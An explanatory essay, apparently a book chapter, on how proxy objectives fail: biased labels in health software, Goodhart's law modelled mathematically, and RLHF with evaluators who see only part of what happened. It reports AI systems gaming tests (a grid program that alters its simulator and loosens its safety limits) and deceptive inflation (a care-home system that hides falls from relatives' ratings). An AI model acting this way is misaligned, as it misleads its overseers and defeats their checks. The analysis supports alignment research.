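A complete record can still measure the wrong thing. American hospitals and insurers use software to find the patients who most need *care management*, a program that gives people with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. One widely used kind of software predicts how much each patient will cost in the coming year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. Cost is this software's *label*, the quantity a model learns to predict.

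Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested such a program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They used the risk scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large teaching hospital to compare the health of patients with the same score. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure readings and diabetes test results. The researchers calculated that treating equally sick patients alike would have raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

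The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so checking its predictions against the bills would not have revealed a problem. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they had received less care. Some had found it harder to get to a doctor or to take time off work, and some may have trusted doctors less or had doctors who did less for them. The model learned this pattern correctly, and its scores made Black patients appear to need less care.

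Obermeyer and colleagues tested the choice of label by training new models on the same inputs to predict different quantities. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The software's manufacturer, working with the researchers, confirmed the bias in a national data set of 3.7 million patients. A label that combined health with cost reduced the bias, measured as the surplus of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score, by 84%.

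The repair was fairly easy, and it used data the hospital already had. But a count of chronic conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed. Everyone in the hospital study had insurance and a primary care doctor. A man who avoids doctors has no chronic conditions on file, so changing the label from cost to diagnoses wouldn't move him up the list. Treatment can also distort a record in the other direction. Asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients, for example, because hospitals had given those with asthma more intensive care.

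### How far a rich file determines a life

Sociologists have tested a version of the idea that enough data about a person can make up for the flaws in each item. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict what would happen to families in an American study. The study follows several thousand children born in large cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents.

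The entrants received data on 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine, with 12,942 variables for each family, drawn from interviews with parents, tests of the children and visits to their homes. For half of the families they also received six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or had taken job training. They had to predict the outcomes for families whose results the organisers had held back. The organisers scored the predictions by

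R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from guessing the average)

where each term is a sum over the held-back families. Perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing the training average for everyone scores 0.

A total of 160 teams submitted valid entries, many using complex machine learning. The best R² scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even at an R² of 0.2, the typical error was about 89% as large as it would have been from guessing the average, because it is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance. The organisers also ran a simple regression with four predictors: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries beat it only slightly. The teams also tended to mispredict the same families.

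Salganik's group then went back to ask why. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families at length and combined what they heard with a standard piece of statistics:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

*Irreducible error* is the spread of outcomes among families with identical data. It measures partial observability, and no algorithm can reduce it without new data about the families. It can come from events after the last interview, circumstances that nobody asked about, and answers that recorded a circumstance poorly. *Learning error* is the difference between a model's prediction and the true average outcome for families with the same data. Training on more families or using a better algorithm can reduce it.

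The Challenge had roughly 2,100 training families and six times as many variables as families, so some of its failure may well have come from learning error. Forty interviews can show what kinds of things the data missed, but not how much of the failure came from missing data and how much from learning error. A much larger data set offers a partial check.

Denmark's government keeps linked registers of nearly everyone's work, income, address and hospital contacts. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues represented the records of several million Danes from 2008 to 2015 as sequences of events, much as a sentence is a sequence of words. They then trained life2vec, a model with the same kind of neural network as language models, on these sequences. One of its tasks was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the following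 four years. It scored 0.41 on a corrected correlation coefficient, where random guessing gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. That was about 11% better than the best comparison method. The methods compared included life tables, logistic regression and simpler neural networks.

The improvement is real, but death is a relatively easy outcome to predict. The registers record a cancer diagnosis before the patient dies, whereas a layoff in the Challenge could depend on a decision the employer hadn't yet made. A model with a score like this can still be wrong about many individuals. Suppose it correctly flags 80% of the people who will die within four years and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Among 10,000 middle-aged residents, 150 of whom will die, it flags 120 of those 150 along with 1,970 others. That would be a decent list for offering free check-ups, but nobody should use it to decide who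 gets a risky operation.

Both studies are about predicting the future, which is harder than detecting what is happening now. A system monitoring a patient's heart doesn't need to predict her next four years to call an ambulance when her heart stops. The studies are more relevant to plans whose benefits arrive later, such as deciding which nine-year-old will need a tutor at fifteen, and to the belief that enough data about a person can make up for whatever nobody measured.

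### What language models already know

People have written about what they want, fear and regret in novels, court judgments, advice columns, obituaries and arguments with strangers. This writing is a much larger body of data than any register, and language models have trained on a large part of it. On the most optimistic view, this training solves the problem of telling a system what people value.

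Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, gave an older and more pessimistic view in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. A man wants a genie to get his mother out of a building, and he defines the wish as increasing her distance from the building's center. An explosion that threw her body out of the building would satisfy that wish. Adding conditions doesn't help much, because there are always more ways to achieve the stated result than the man can imagine. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only if it includes an entire human morality.

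*Constitutional AI Alignment*, an essay on the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, accepts that conclusion but denies that it is bad news. The essay argues that a model trained on tens of trillions of words and word fragments already understands human morality in all its subtlety and many cultural versions, so nobody has to write it out again. Designers need only a "verbal pointer", a text that picks out the right part of what the model has learned. The pointer can be short even if what it points to would take many bits to specify. In early experiments, Anthropic asked a model to judge which answers were as harmless and ethical as possible, and according to the essay, even this brief instruction worked surprisingly well. The current document uses about 22,000 words to add nuance and reasons.

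This is a strong argument, and it answers some of the difficulties that earlier designers faced. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted a robot that could work out what its community would think of breaking a vase, but had no way to build one. Any current language model can make that judgment. It would also almost certainly answer no if asked whether moving dying patients across a county line, so that their deaths drop out of the town's count, serves the purpose of keeping residents alive. The written record even helps with missing data. The town's registers don't record which widowers stop cooking, but many people have written about their widowed fathers.

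The essay acknowledges two limits. First, understanding morality does not make a model act on it. Training has to produce aligned behavior, it argues, because a model that imitates people will also pick up their selfishness. Second, a model's learned picture of the world contains contradictions, between fiction and fact and between rival moral theories, so a pointer into it can pick out several conflicting things.

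Whose morality an AI system ends up following can partly be measured. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people in all, about the kinds of answer they preferred from an AI system, and compared these preferences with the answers of 21 leading models. The people differed from one another far more than the models did. The researchers also found that a common method of collecting preferences can't correct this. If the candidate answers all come from models with similar leanings, people who want a different kind of answer can't choose one.

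That study measures how models respond by default, but they may have learned about values they don't display. Tao, Viberg and colleagues found some evidence of this in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024). They put questions from international values surveys to several versions of OpenAI's GPT models, whose answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer versions to answer as someone from a particular country, the answers moved closer to those of people there in 71% to 81% of cases. So the models had learned a good deal about other countries' values, and a more specific prompt could bring it out. This knowledge is probably thinnest for people who have written little, whom models learn about largely from outsiders' writing.

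The values common in Peru or Denmark are only a rough guide to what one person there wants. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer a standard social survey as that person would. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

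A larger set of tests, reported in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), had weaker results. Peng, Toubia and colleagues built a simulated "twin" of each participant from the person's answers to about 500 earlier questions. They then ran 19 new studies on the participants and the twins and compared them on 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged about 0.2. The detailed personal data helped rank people relative to one another but did little to predict a given person's exact answer. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, who are not the people a protective system is most likely to overlook.

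The two results may differ because many survey questions in the earlier test were close to things people had talked about in their interviews, while the new studies often put people in situations they had never described. Newer models may do better at both. But the participants in each case had answered hours of questions, and the researchers were testing opinions and choices, which people can at least be asked about.

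Suppose a man of eighty has sent no message since last evening. A language model can supply a lot that the town's records lack. It can estimate how often such a silence means a fall, warn that he may hide a fall from his children, and suggest that a neighbor with a key would upset him less than an ambulance crew. This can improve the policy on how to respond to such silences, but the model can't tell whether he is on the floor now, because nobody has recorded that.

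## What happens to the parts of welfare an objective leaves out

Even with a sensor in every kitchen, a town system that maximises the number of living residents has a reason to confine them, perhaps by moving an eighty-year-old man to a locked ward where his friends can't visit. How far a system goes with such measures depends on what its objective omits and on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard and how effectively the system searches for ways to raise the objective.

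Governments ran into this problem long before anyone had it with machines. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control the economy. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark, and Marilyn Strathern popularized it in the form "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This rule of thumb, now called *Goodhart's law*, doesn't specify how much damage to expect or whether some measures remain reliable as targets. Researchers have since tried to answer these questions with mathematical models.

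### Four attributes and one budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. A person's utility goes up with every attribute. Every attribute uses limited resources, so beyond some point, raising one means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person can't list all L attributes, so she gives the system a proxy objective that includes only J of them. The system then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go. The system has full information about the modeled world, so any damage comes from the objective and not from missing data.

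Their example is a program that chooses what people see online, and its four attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The same numbers can describe the man of eighty. Let A be his safety at home, B his medical care, C his company and D his freedom to go where he likes. His utility is A + B + C + D, and the town's resources limit him to

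A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

with a floor of zero for each attribute. The squares make each further point more expensive. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15.

He starts at (1, 1, 7, 7). He sees his friends every day and goes where he pleases, but he has a loose stair and untreated high blood pressure. The town's objective is A + B, and the system raises A and B equally, lowering C and D equally to do so.

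| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does him a lot of good. It fixes the stair and treats his blood pressure, and he gives up a few outings for appointments. His utility peaks at 20, the highest the budget allows, and then falls. By the third row he is no better off than when the system started. In the last step the proxy rises by about 0.14, while he loses the last of his company and freedom. A council that looked only at A + B would see improvement at every step.

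Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if the system's changes settle down to a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value in that state. This holds for any continuous proxy that leaves out at least one attribute and increases with each one it includes. To prove this, suppose the man still had a little company in the final state. The system could raise the proxy by taking some of that company away and spending the freed resources on his safety, so the state wouldn't be final.

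This needn't leave him worse off than before. Under the same budget, a system that maximizes the sum of the attributes in its objective ends at a utility of 10 if the objective includes one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. If the town had listed everything except freedom, the man would have lost all his freedom, but his utility would still have risen from 16 to 17.3. The choice of attributes also matters. If the town had listed only company and freedom, which he already had plenty of, his utility would have fallen from the first step.

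Theorem 2, the paper's stronger result, concerns how far utility can fall. For any level of utility u, however low, the theorem assumes that the possible states with utility of at least u form a *compact* set. This roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction gives a result that is either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, fully optimising any incomplete proxy leads to a utility of u or less, provided the lower limit on an omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that this guarantee fails if the condition does.

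Compactness ensures that, among all the states in which the person's utility is at least u, one has the highest proxy value. From that state, the system can raise the proxy further by slightly lowering an omitted attribute and raising a mentioned one. The proxy is then higher than in any state with utility of at least u, so a system that maximizes the proxy must end up in a state with utility below u.

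To illustrate this, suppose that keeping an attribute at level x uses 2 to the power x units of the budget, that the budget is 4, and that the man starts with all four attributes at 0. This replaces the budget of squares, which doesn't work here because a negative number has a positive square. If the system pushes C and D down to −10, it can raise A and B almost to 1 each, and the man's utility is about −18. If it pushes them to −100, his utility is about −198, and A and B are still just under 1. After the first few points, lowering C and D raises A and B by almost nothing, but the system continues as long as there is any gain.

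In real people, attributes such as pain or fear may well have floors this deep. The model's treatment of resources is easier to dispute, because it assumes that the system can lower any attribute without making any other harder to maintain. If loneliness makes the man ill, taking away his company harms his health, and the proof of Theorem 1 no longer works. A system that maximized his health would then leave him only as much company as his health required.

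An objective that mentions everything people value can still leave them worse off. In a 2026 review of the model, Neth pointed out that a proxy can be simpler than what people value and still respond to every attribute, a case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell hadn't considered. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, took up his suggestion and found a condition under which such proxies can still be catastrophic. The man's case gives a milder example. Suppose the town's objective is A + B + 0.1C + 0.1D. With the original budget of 100, the system ends at about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), where his utility is 15.5, less than he started with. If C and D had half the weight of A and B, he would end at 19, so a roughly correct weight provides most of the benefit of a correct one, while a token weight provides very little.

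### Freezing and revising

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined two remedies. The simpler one is to forbid the system to change any attribute that its objective omits. If C and D can't change, any rise in A + B raises the man's utility, so optimisation can't hurt him. But it doesn't help him if he starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), because his company and freedom use 98 of the 100 units, and the remaining 2 are just enough to keep A and B at 1. Had he started at (1, 1, 5, 5), with 48 units unused, the system could have raised his utility to 20 under the same rule.

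The paper acknowledges that it would be hard to build a system that avoids affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, and general methods for limiting side effects have the same difficulty. Holding those attributes strictly fixed can also do harm when something other than the system would change them. If the man's sister moved to the town, he would have more company, and a system that had to keep C at 7 would have a reason to keep her away.

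The other remedy is for a person to revise the objective as the system works. At regular intervals she checks the state of the world, then gives the system a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the system off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the system might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one before she could react. In the worst case, her best choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assumed that the system is *efficient*, meaning it never takes more from the omitted attributes than it needs to raise the proxy.

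The person then has to choose which attributes to mention. The paper defines the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. With the budget of squares, this is 1/(2x) for an attribute at level x, so at (1, 1, 7, 7) it is 0.5 for safety and medical care and about 0.07 for company and freedom. Suppose the proxy consists of the J most sensitive attributes, with the same value people give them. Theorem 3 shows that any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises utility, as long as the state stays close to where it was when she chose. If the system moves slowly enough, she can choose again after each small change and keep utility rising. For the man, she would keep mentioning safety and medical care until all four attributes were at 5, then switch the system off with his utility at 20.

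He was lucky in his starting point, because the guarantee no longer applies once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. Suppose he starts instead at (1, 1, 1, 9.85), with a lot of freedom and little else. His utility is 12.85, far below 20, but three attributes tie for most sensitive and the proxy can include only two, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

Combining the remedies solves this. At each revision the person mentions the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the system freezes the rest. She might first mention A and D, and the system would set both to 7, giving (7, 1, 1, 7). Mentioning A and B next gives (5, 5, 1, 7), and then mentioning C and D gives (5, 5, 5, 5). Her utility rises from 12.85 to 16, then 18, then 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this procedure always reaches the best possible state if utility has no increasing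 returns and the budget is similarly well behaved.

Both versions of revising depend on a person who sees the true state each time. She also has to know how much each attribute matters and how many resources it takes, which is close to knowing the utility function she supposedly couldn't write down. A daughter may well know that her father now needs company more than another check-up, even if she could never write a formula for his welfare. But if she sees only A and B, she can't tell from those two numbers that 5 was the place to stop.

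### When pursuing a rough measure still helps

In the man's case the proxy goes wrong because safety and company compete for resources. A measure can also go wrong through error, and the outcome then depends on what the errors look like. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied this with a simple equation,

M = G + ξ

where G is the real goal, M is the measure and ξ is the discrepancy between them. They represented optimisation by keeping only the cases where M is above some threshold and then raising the threshold.

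Suppose the town has thousands of possible plans for the winter. G is the number of deaths a plan would prevent, compared with the average plan, and M is the system's prediction of G. Suppose also that G and the prediction errors are independent, both follow bell curves, and the variance of G is four times that of the errors. Then choosing a plan with a very high M works well, because on average about 80% of its predicted advantage is real, however high M is. Among the plans with the highest M, the scores are so similar that M is almost useless for telling which plan is better. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign* Goodhart, because the measure stops being informative while the goal keeps improving.

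If errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are extremely rare. If their distribution has a *heavy tail*, huge errors are still rare, but much less so. In the town, the plan to move dying patients across the county line could score higher than any real improvement in care. When huge errors are common enough compared with huge successes, a plan with an extraordinary score probably got it through an error. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation is useful while the goal has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier.

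Majka and El-Mhamdi found that how the goal and the error are related matters too. In one of their examples, the error has a heavy tail, the goal has a light one, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. As the threshold rises, the average value of the goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value. For one version of the error distribution, doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter. Surprisingly, the fall is faster when the error's tail is lighter, though still heavier than the goal's. A heavy-tailed error is therefore a useful warning sign, but the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how much of the goal is lost.

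These results suggest that Goodhart's law is less bleak than its slogan, but a council can't easily tell which case it is in. Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that in practice nobody observes the goal or the discrepancy, and they suggest combining several measures so that their errors partly cancel. This would help with random errors in the town's predictions, but would do little about the error from the county line if every measure came from the same death register.

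Including too much in an objective can also be dangerous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a small reward for something useful only as a means. Suppose an ambulance earns 1,000 points for a rescue, then spends a thousand minutes returning and getting ready again. Because readiness saves lives, a council adds a bonus of 50 points for each minute an ambulance stands ready. A system that maximizes average points will then keep every ambulance in the garage, where each one earns 50 points a minute, compared with about one point a minute from rescues.

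### How much a designer would have to specify

Each of these failures has a fairly obvious fix once somebody spots it. The town could mention company, count deaths across the county line or drop the bonus. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much a designer would have to specify to rule out every such failure in advance. They studied *consequentialist* objectives, which score only the outcome, such as whether a resident is alive, and not the actions that led to it. Designers like these objectives because they can reward a system for results no person knows how to achieve, such as curing a disease.

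Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first, *contemporary value*, is the best that a policy can do on average without any information about the world or what people want. For example, an untrained robot that falls over and stays there is useless but does little harm. The second, *primordial value*, is what people get on average from a highly capable system that understands the world but has an objective unrelated to what they want. Such a system would rearrange the world to suit its objective, and the result would probably be much worse for people than the untrained robot. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold that the analyst sets somewhere between the two baselines. This definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word, since a threshold at the contemporary value makes any result worse than leaving the system idle a catastrophe.

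One of their examples is a program that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its objective rewards it for few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the program loosens the limits and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. Both scores look excellent, but the risk of a disastrous blackout rises. A program that wrote random code could hardly have done this, because nobody would have accepted its changes.

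Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a proxy must contain about people's true preferences if a perfectly capable system is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Here v is the safety threshold. The baseline term q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of what people get when the system pursues an unrelated objective. For each outcome, there is some chance that a fully informed system could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be. The *attainability* p is the highest of these chances.

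Suppose v is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The bracket comes to about 2.33, so the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple case in which all possible futures are sorted at random into a million groups. One future in a hundred is acceptable. Only one group will turn out to be achievable, and the designer has to write the objective before anyone knows which. The system later finds the achievable group and picks the future in it that the objective scores highest. For that future to be acceptable half the time, the objective needs about 2.33 bits of information about the group. Since any group could turn out to be the achievable one, the designer has to supply this much information for all million of them.

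A requirement of 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, the plain text of a short novel, and a town council could produce that much in a year of meetings. Marklund and colleagues suggest the requirement could be far larger, because specifying one outcome for a coding program might take terabytes and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracketed term in their formula grows with the information needed to pick out some acceptable outcome, which can be much less than a full description of it. The requirement reaches terabytes per outcome only if acceptable futures are unimaginably rare. If one future in a hundred is acceptable, picking one out takes fewer than seven bits, even if describing it in full would take terabytes.

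Attainability has a much larger effect on the minimum. If p is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 290 gigabytes. Nobody knows the right value for a town or a grid, so the theorem is more useful for identifying what the difficulty depends on than for measuring it. Because the theorem gives only a minimum, a small result wouldn't show that an objective was safe.

### Whether values generalise

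The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning how good one is gives no information about any other. But people's values are related. Anyone who knows that it is bad for one resident to freeze can conclude that it is bad for her neighbor too.

Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version. They divide outcomes into cells, assume that all outcomes in a cell are equally good, and assume independence only between cells. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of a cell. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same circumstances. If one outcome in a cell can't be achieved, the others probably can't be either, so a cell is barely more attainable than a single outcome.

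The argument depends heavily on that step. The man of eighty is safe and well next spring in many possible futures, which differ in the weather, what he eats and who wins at cards. Suppose there are a million such futures, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being achievable. The chance that at least one is achievable is then about 63%. If no cell has a higher chance than that, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 3.7.

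The truth is probably between these extremes and may depend on how capable the system is. In ordinary futures, there is nearly always some achievable way for the man to be safe and well, and what people have already said covers most such cases. A very capable system could also bring about futures unlike any that people have considered, and it may learn little about those from what people have said about ordinary life.

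Pretraining, in which a language model learns from a vast archive of text, may already supply the missing information. Marklund and colleagues don't discuss this, but in their result every bit about people's preferences that reaches the proxy counts, whatever its source. If a model trains on ten trillion word fragments, and only one in a million carries a single bit about what people value, that makes ten million bits. This is more than four times the minimum in the example above, but far less than a billion terabytes, which no archive of human writing could supply.

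Pretraining also makes it less plausible to assume, as the theorem does, that the proxy reflects the designer's preferences and otherwise has no connection with how the world works. Human writing is full of information about how the world works, including which futures are achievable. An objective built with a pretrained model could therefore concentrate on the cases likely to arise, which the designer in the theorem cannot do. This is good reason to think the theorem overstates the difficulty for language models. It doesn't show that they are safe, because a model can contain a lot of information about what people value and still be trained on an objective that measures something cruder.

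### Stopping short of the maximum

The theorem also assumes a system that understands its world completely and finds the best possible policy for its proxy. Rohin Shah, who wrote the AI safety digest Alignment Newsletter, called Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper a nice formalisation of several important ideas, but he doubted that maximising a utility function is a good model of how AI systems will behave by default. Marklund and colleagues leave a similar gap. They say their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, but they also note that developers usually stop training early and then release a model that no longer learns and doesn't explicitly optimise an objective in use. They leave open whether such a model might still act as if it did.

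They do study a weaker optimiser. It starts with the policies that look best without any information, choosing among them at random, and then shifts its choices towards those with a higher expected proxy reward. The chance of choosing a policy is proportional to

e^(λ × expected proxy reward)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the system ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring policy. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any limit on information, however small, there is some proxy within the limit and some λ above zero at which the system does better than contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others. They call this *Goldilocks' Law*, because the right amount of capability is neither too much nor too little. The man's path has the same shape, with his utility peaking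 when the proxy is at 71% of its maximum.

The result is weaker than its name suggests. It shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and the proof constructs one by adding random noise to a faint copy of people's true preferences. It provides no way to find the right λ for a given proxy. The gain may be tiny, and with some proxies even the lightest pressure does harm.

An example from Cross and colleagues can show this. A system controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains are approaching. People value the four possible settings as follows, and the system's proxy assigns the same values to three of them.

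| Setting | Value to people | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A system that sets the switches at random achieves an average value of 0.5. Under the formula above, the average is about 0.49 at λ = 1 and 0.26 at λ = 10, and it keeps falling towards zero as λ increases. Stopping early limits the damage, but applying some pressure is never better than applying none.

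Cross and colleagues used the junction to illustrate a general theorem. In a world with finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect, a proxy can be wrong about a single state and still be catastrophic under full optimisation. A designer who checks for overall agreement could rule this out only by requiring complete agreement. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches, so one mistake becomes a smaller and smaller share of them. The theorem shows that such a proxy can pass the check, not that training would produce it. A mistake about an unremarkable setting would do far less damage than one that ranks a crash highest. Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit optimisation pressure as well as improve their training.

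Developers already limit how strongly a system optimizes its objective to some extent. They often train a language model with a penalty for moving too far from its pretrained version, or stop the training early. Both methods also limit how much good the system can do. A town that wanted only modest help might accept that, but someone hoping for a cure for cancer would be giving up a lot.

### Objectives that change

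Marklund and colleagues suggest learning people's preferences online as a way to reduce risk without giving up capability. Their theorem concerns an objective that the designer fixes before the system learns about its world, but they note that the objective could instead keep changing. The designer could comment on the behavior she sees, and the system could ask her about outcomes it is unsure of and pick up clues from its surroundings about what she wants. They consider this approach promising but leave it to future work to establish when it would avert a catastrophe.

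Their simple case suggests that waiting could greatly reduce the information a designer has to supply. The designer needed 2.3 million bits because she had to prepare for a million groups of futures, only one of which would turn out to be achievable. If she could wait until the system had found that group, the minimum would be about 2.33 bits, which she could supply by answering a few yes-or-no questions. This agrees with the example of the man. A person who kept revising a two-attribute objective could bring him to 20, while any fixed objective that added up two attributes would eventually leave him at 14.1.

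But those few answers have to be right. Suppose the system asks the man's daughter whether he should move to the locked ward and shows her his safety and medical scores for each choice. She may say yes because she doesn't know how often his friends visit.

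## When the people who judge the system cannot see everything

People who answer a system's questions or rate its work can rely only on their own observations. Revising an objective step by step works only if whoever revises it sees the true state, and the usual theory of RLHF makes a similar assumption. In RLHF, people choose between pairs of episodes of the system's behavior, such as two weeks of care for the same man. A program fits a score to their choices, and training then pushes the system towards behavior that scores well. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* what this process produces when the people can't see everything that happened.

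Let G be the *return* of an episode, meaning the total value of what happened in it by the evaluator's own standards. Theorists usually assume that evaluators are a little unreliable, and that one prefers episode 1 to episode 2 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. If the two episodes are equally good, she picks each half the time, and if one is much better, she nearly always picks it. How often she picks an episode therefore reveals how much better or worse it is than the other. With enough comparisons, the program can recover G for every episode, up to a constant that makes no difference to which policy is best.

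Lang and colleagues changed one part of this. Their evaluator sees only an observation of each episode, such as a log, and forms a *belief*, which is a probability for each thing that might have happened given what she saw. She then chooses between episodes by their judged return:

judged return = sum over possible episodes of (her belief in the episode) × G

The person judging the system knows that her view is partial, and she cares only about what really happened. But a program built on the assumption that she saw everything treats her estimate of the return as the true return, so training maximizes her estimate. This situation is common, for instance when people who use ChatGPT to search the web rate its answers without having seen the pages it read.

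### A care home with an empty log

Suppose an AI system schedules a care home's staff and writes the daily log, and residents' relatives rate the system from the log. A day without a fall is worth +5 to them and a day with one is worth −5. System A reports everything and prevents falls on 70% of days, so its true value is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 a day. The relatives read about every fall, so they also rate it at 2. System B reports nothing and prevents falls on only 40% of days, so its true value is −1. When the log is empty, the relatives think there is a 90% chance that nobody fell. They therefore rate System B at 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4, and training on their ratings favors System B.

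The relatives could be careful people, since the 90% may have been accurate for the nurses who used to write the log. If the relatives knew System B's policy, they would put the chance at 40% and judge the system at −1. Lang and colleagues note that, in general, an ideal reasoner who knows the exact policy and how the world works would estimate the policy's average return correctly without observing anything. But real evaluators don't know the policy, and it keeps changing during training.

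System B also has no incentive to prevent falls, because an equally silent system that prevented none would get the same 4. A system that logged only the good days would be judged higher, because the relatives would give it 5 on days without a fall and 4 on the rest. If it prevented falls on a share x of days, its judged value would be 4 + x, while its true value would be 10x − 5, so each fall prevented would raise its judged value by only a tenth as much as its true value.

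The relatives could become more suspicious of empty logs. If q is the probability they give to an empty log meaning no fall, they rate System B at 10q − 5, which is lower than System A's 2 when q is below 0.7. But suspicion can also lead them to reject the best of the three systems, System C, which logs only the falls and spends the time it saves on the residents. This lets it prevent falls on 80% of days. Its empty logs always mean that nobody fell, but the relatives don't know that.

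| System | Days without a fall | What it logs | True value | Judged value if q = 0.9 | Judged value if q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | Everything | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 40% | Nothing | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 80% | Only falls | 3 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

Trusting relatives choose System B and suspicious ones choose System A. Relatives never choose System C, whatever the value of q. Because System C reports its falls, they rate it at 8q − 5, which is below System B's 10q − 5 for any q above zero.

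### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define the *overestimation error* of an episode as the amount by which its judged return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the judged return falls short of the true return, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher judged return. When q is 0.9, System B shows deceptive inflation relative to System C. Someone falls on 60% of days, and the relatives judge those days at 4 when they were worth −5, so the overestimation error averages 5.4 across all days. The relatives never overestimate System C.

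A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower than the reference policy's. When q is 0.6, the relatives judge each of System C's uneventful days at 1 instead of 5, so they underestimate System C by 3.2 on average. System A removes this error by documenting every day, and more residents fall as a result. The paper compares overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly hour with an adviser proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

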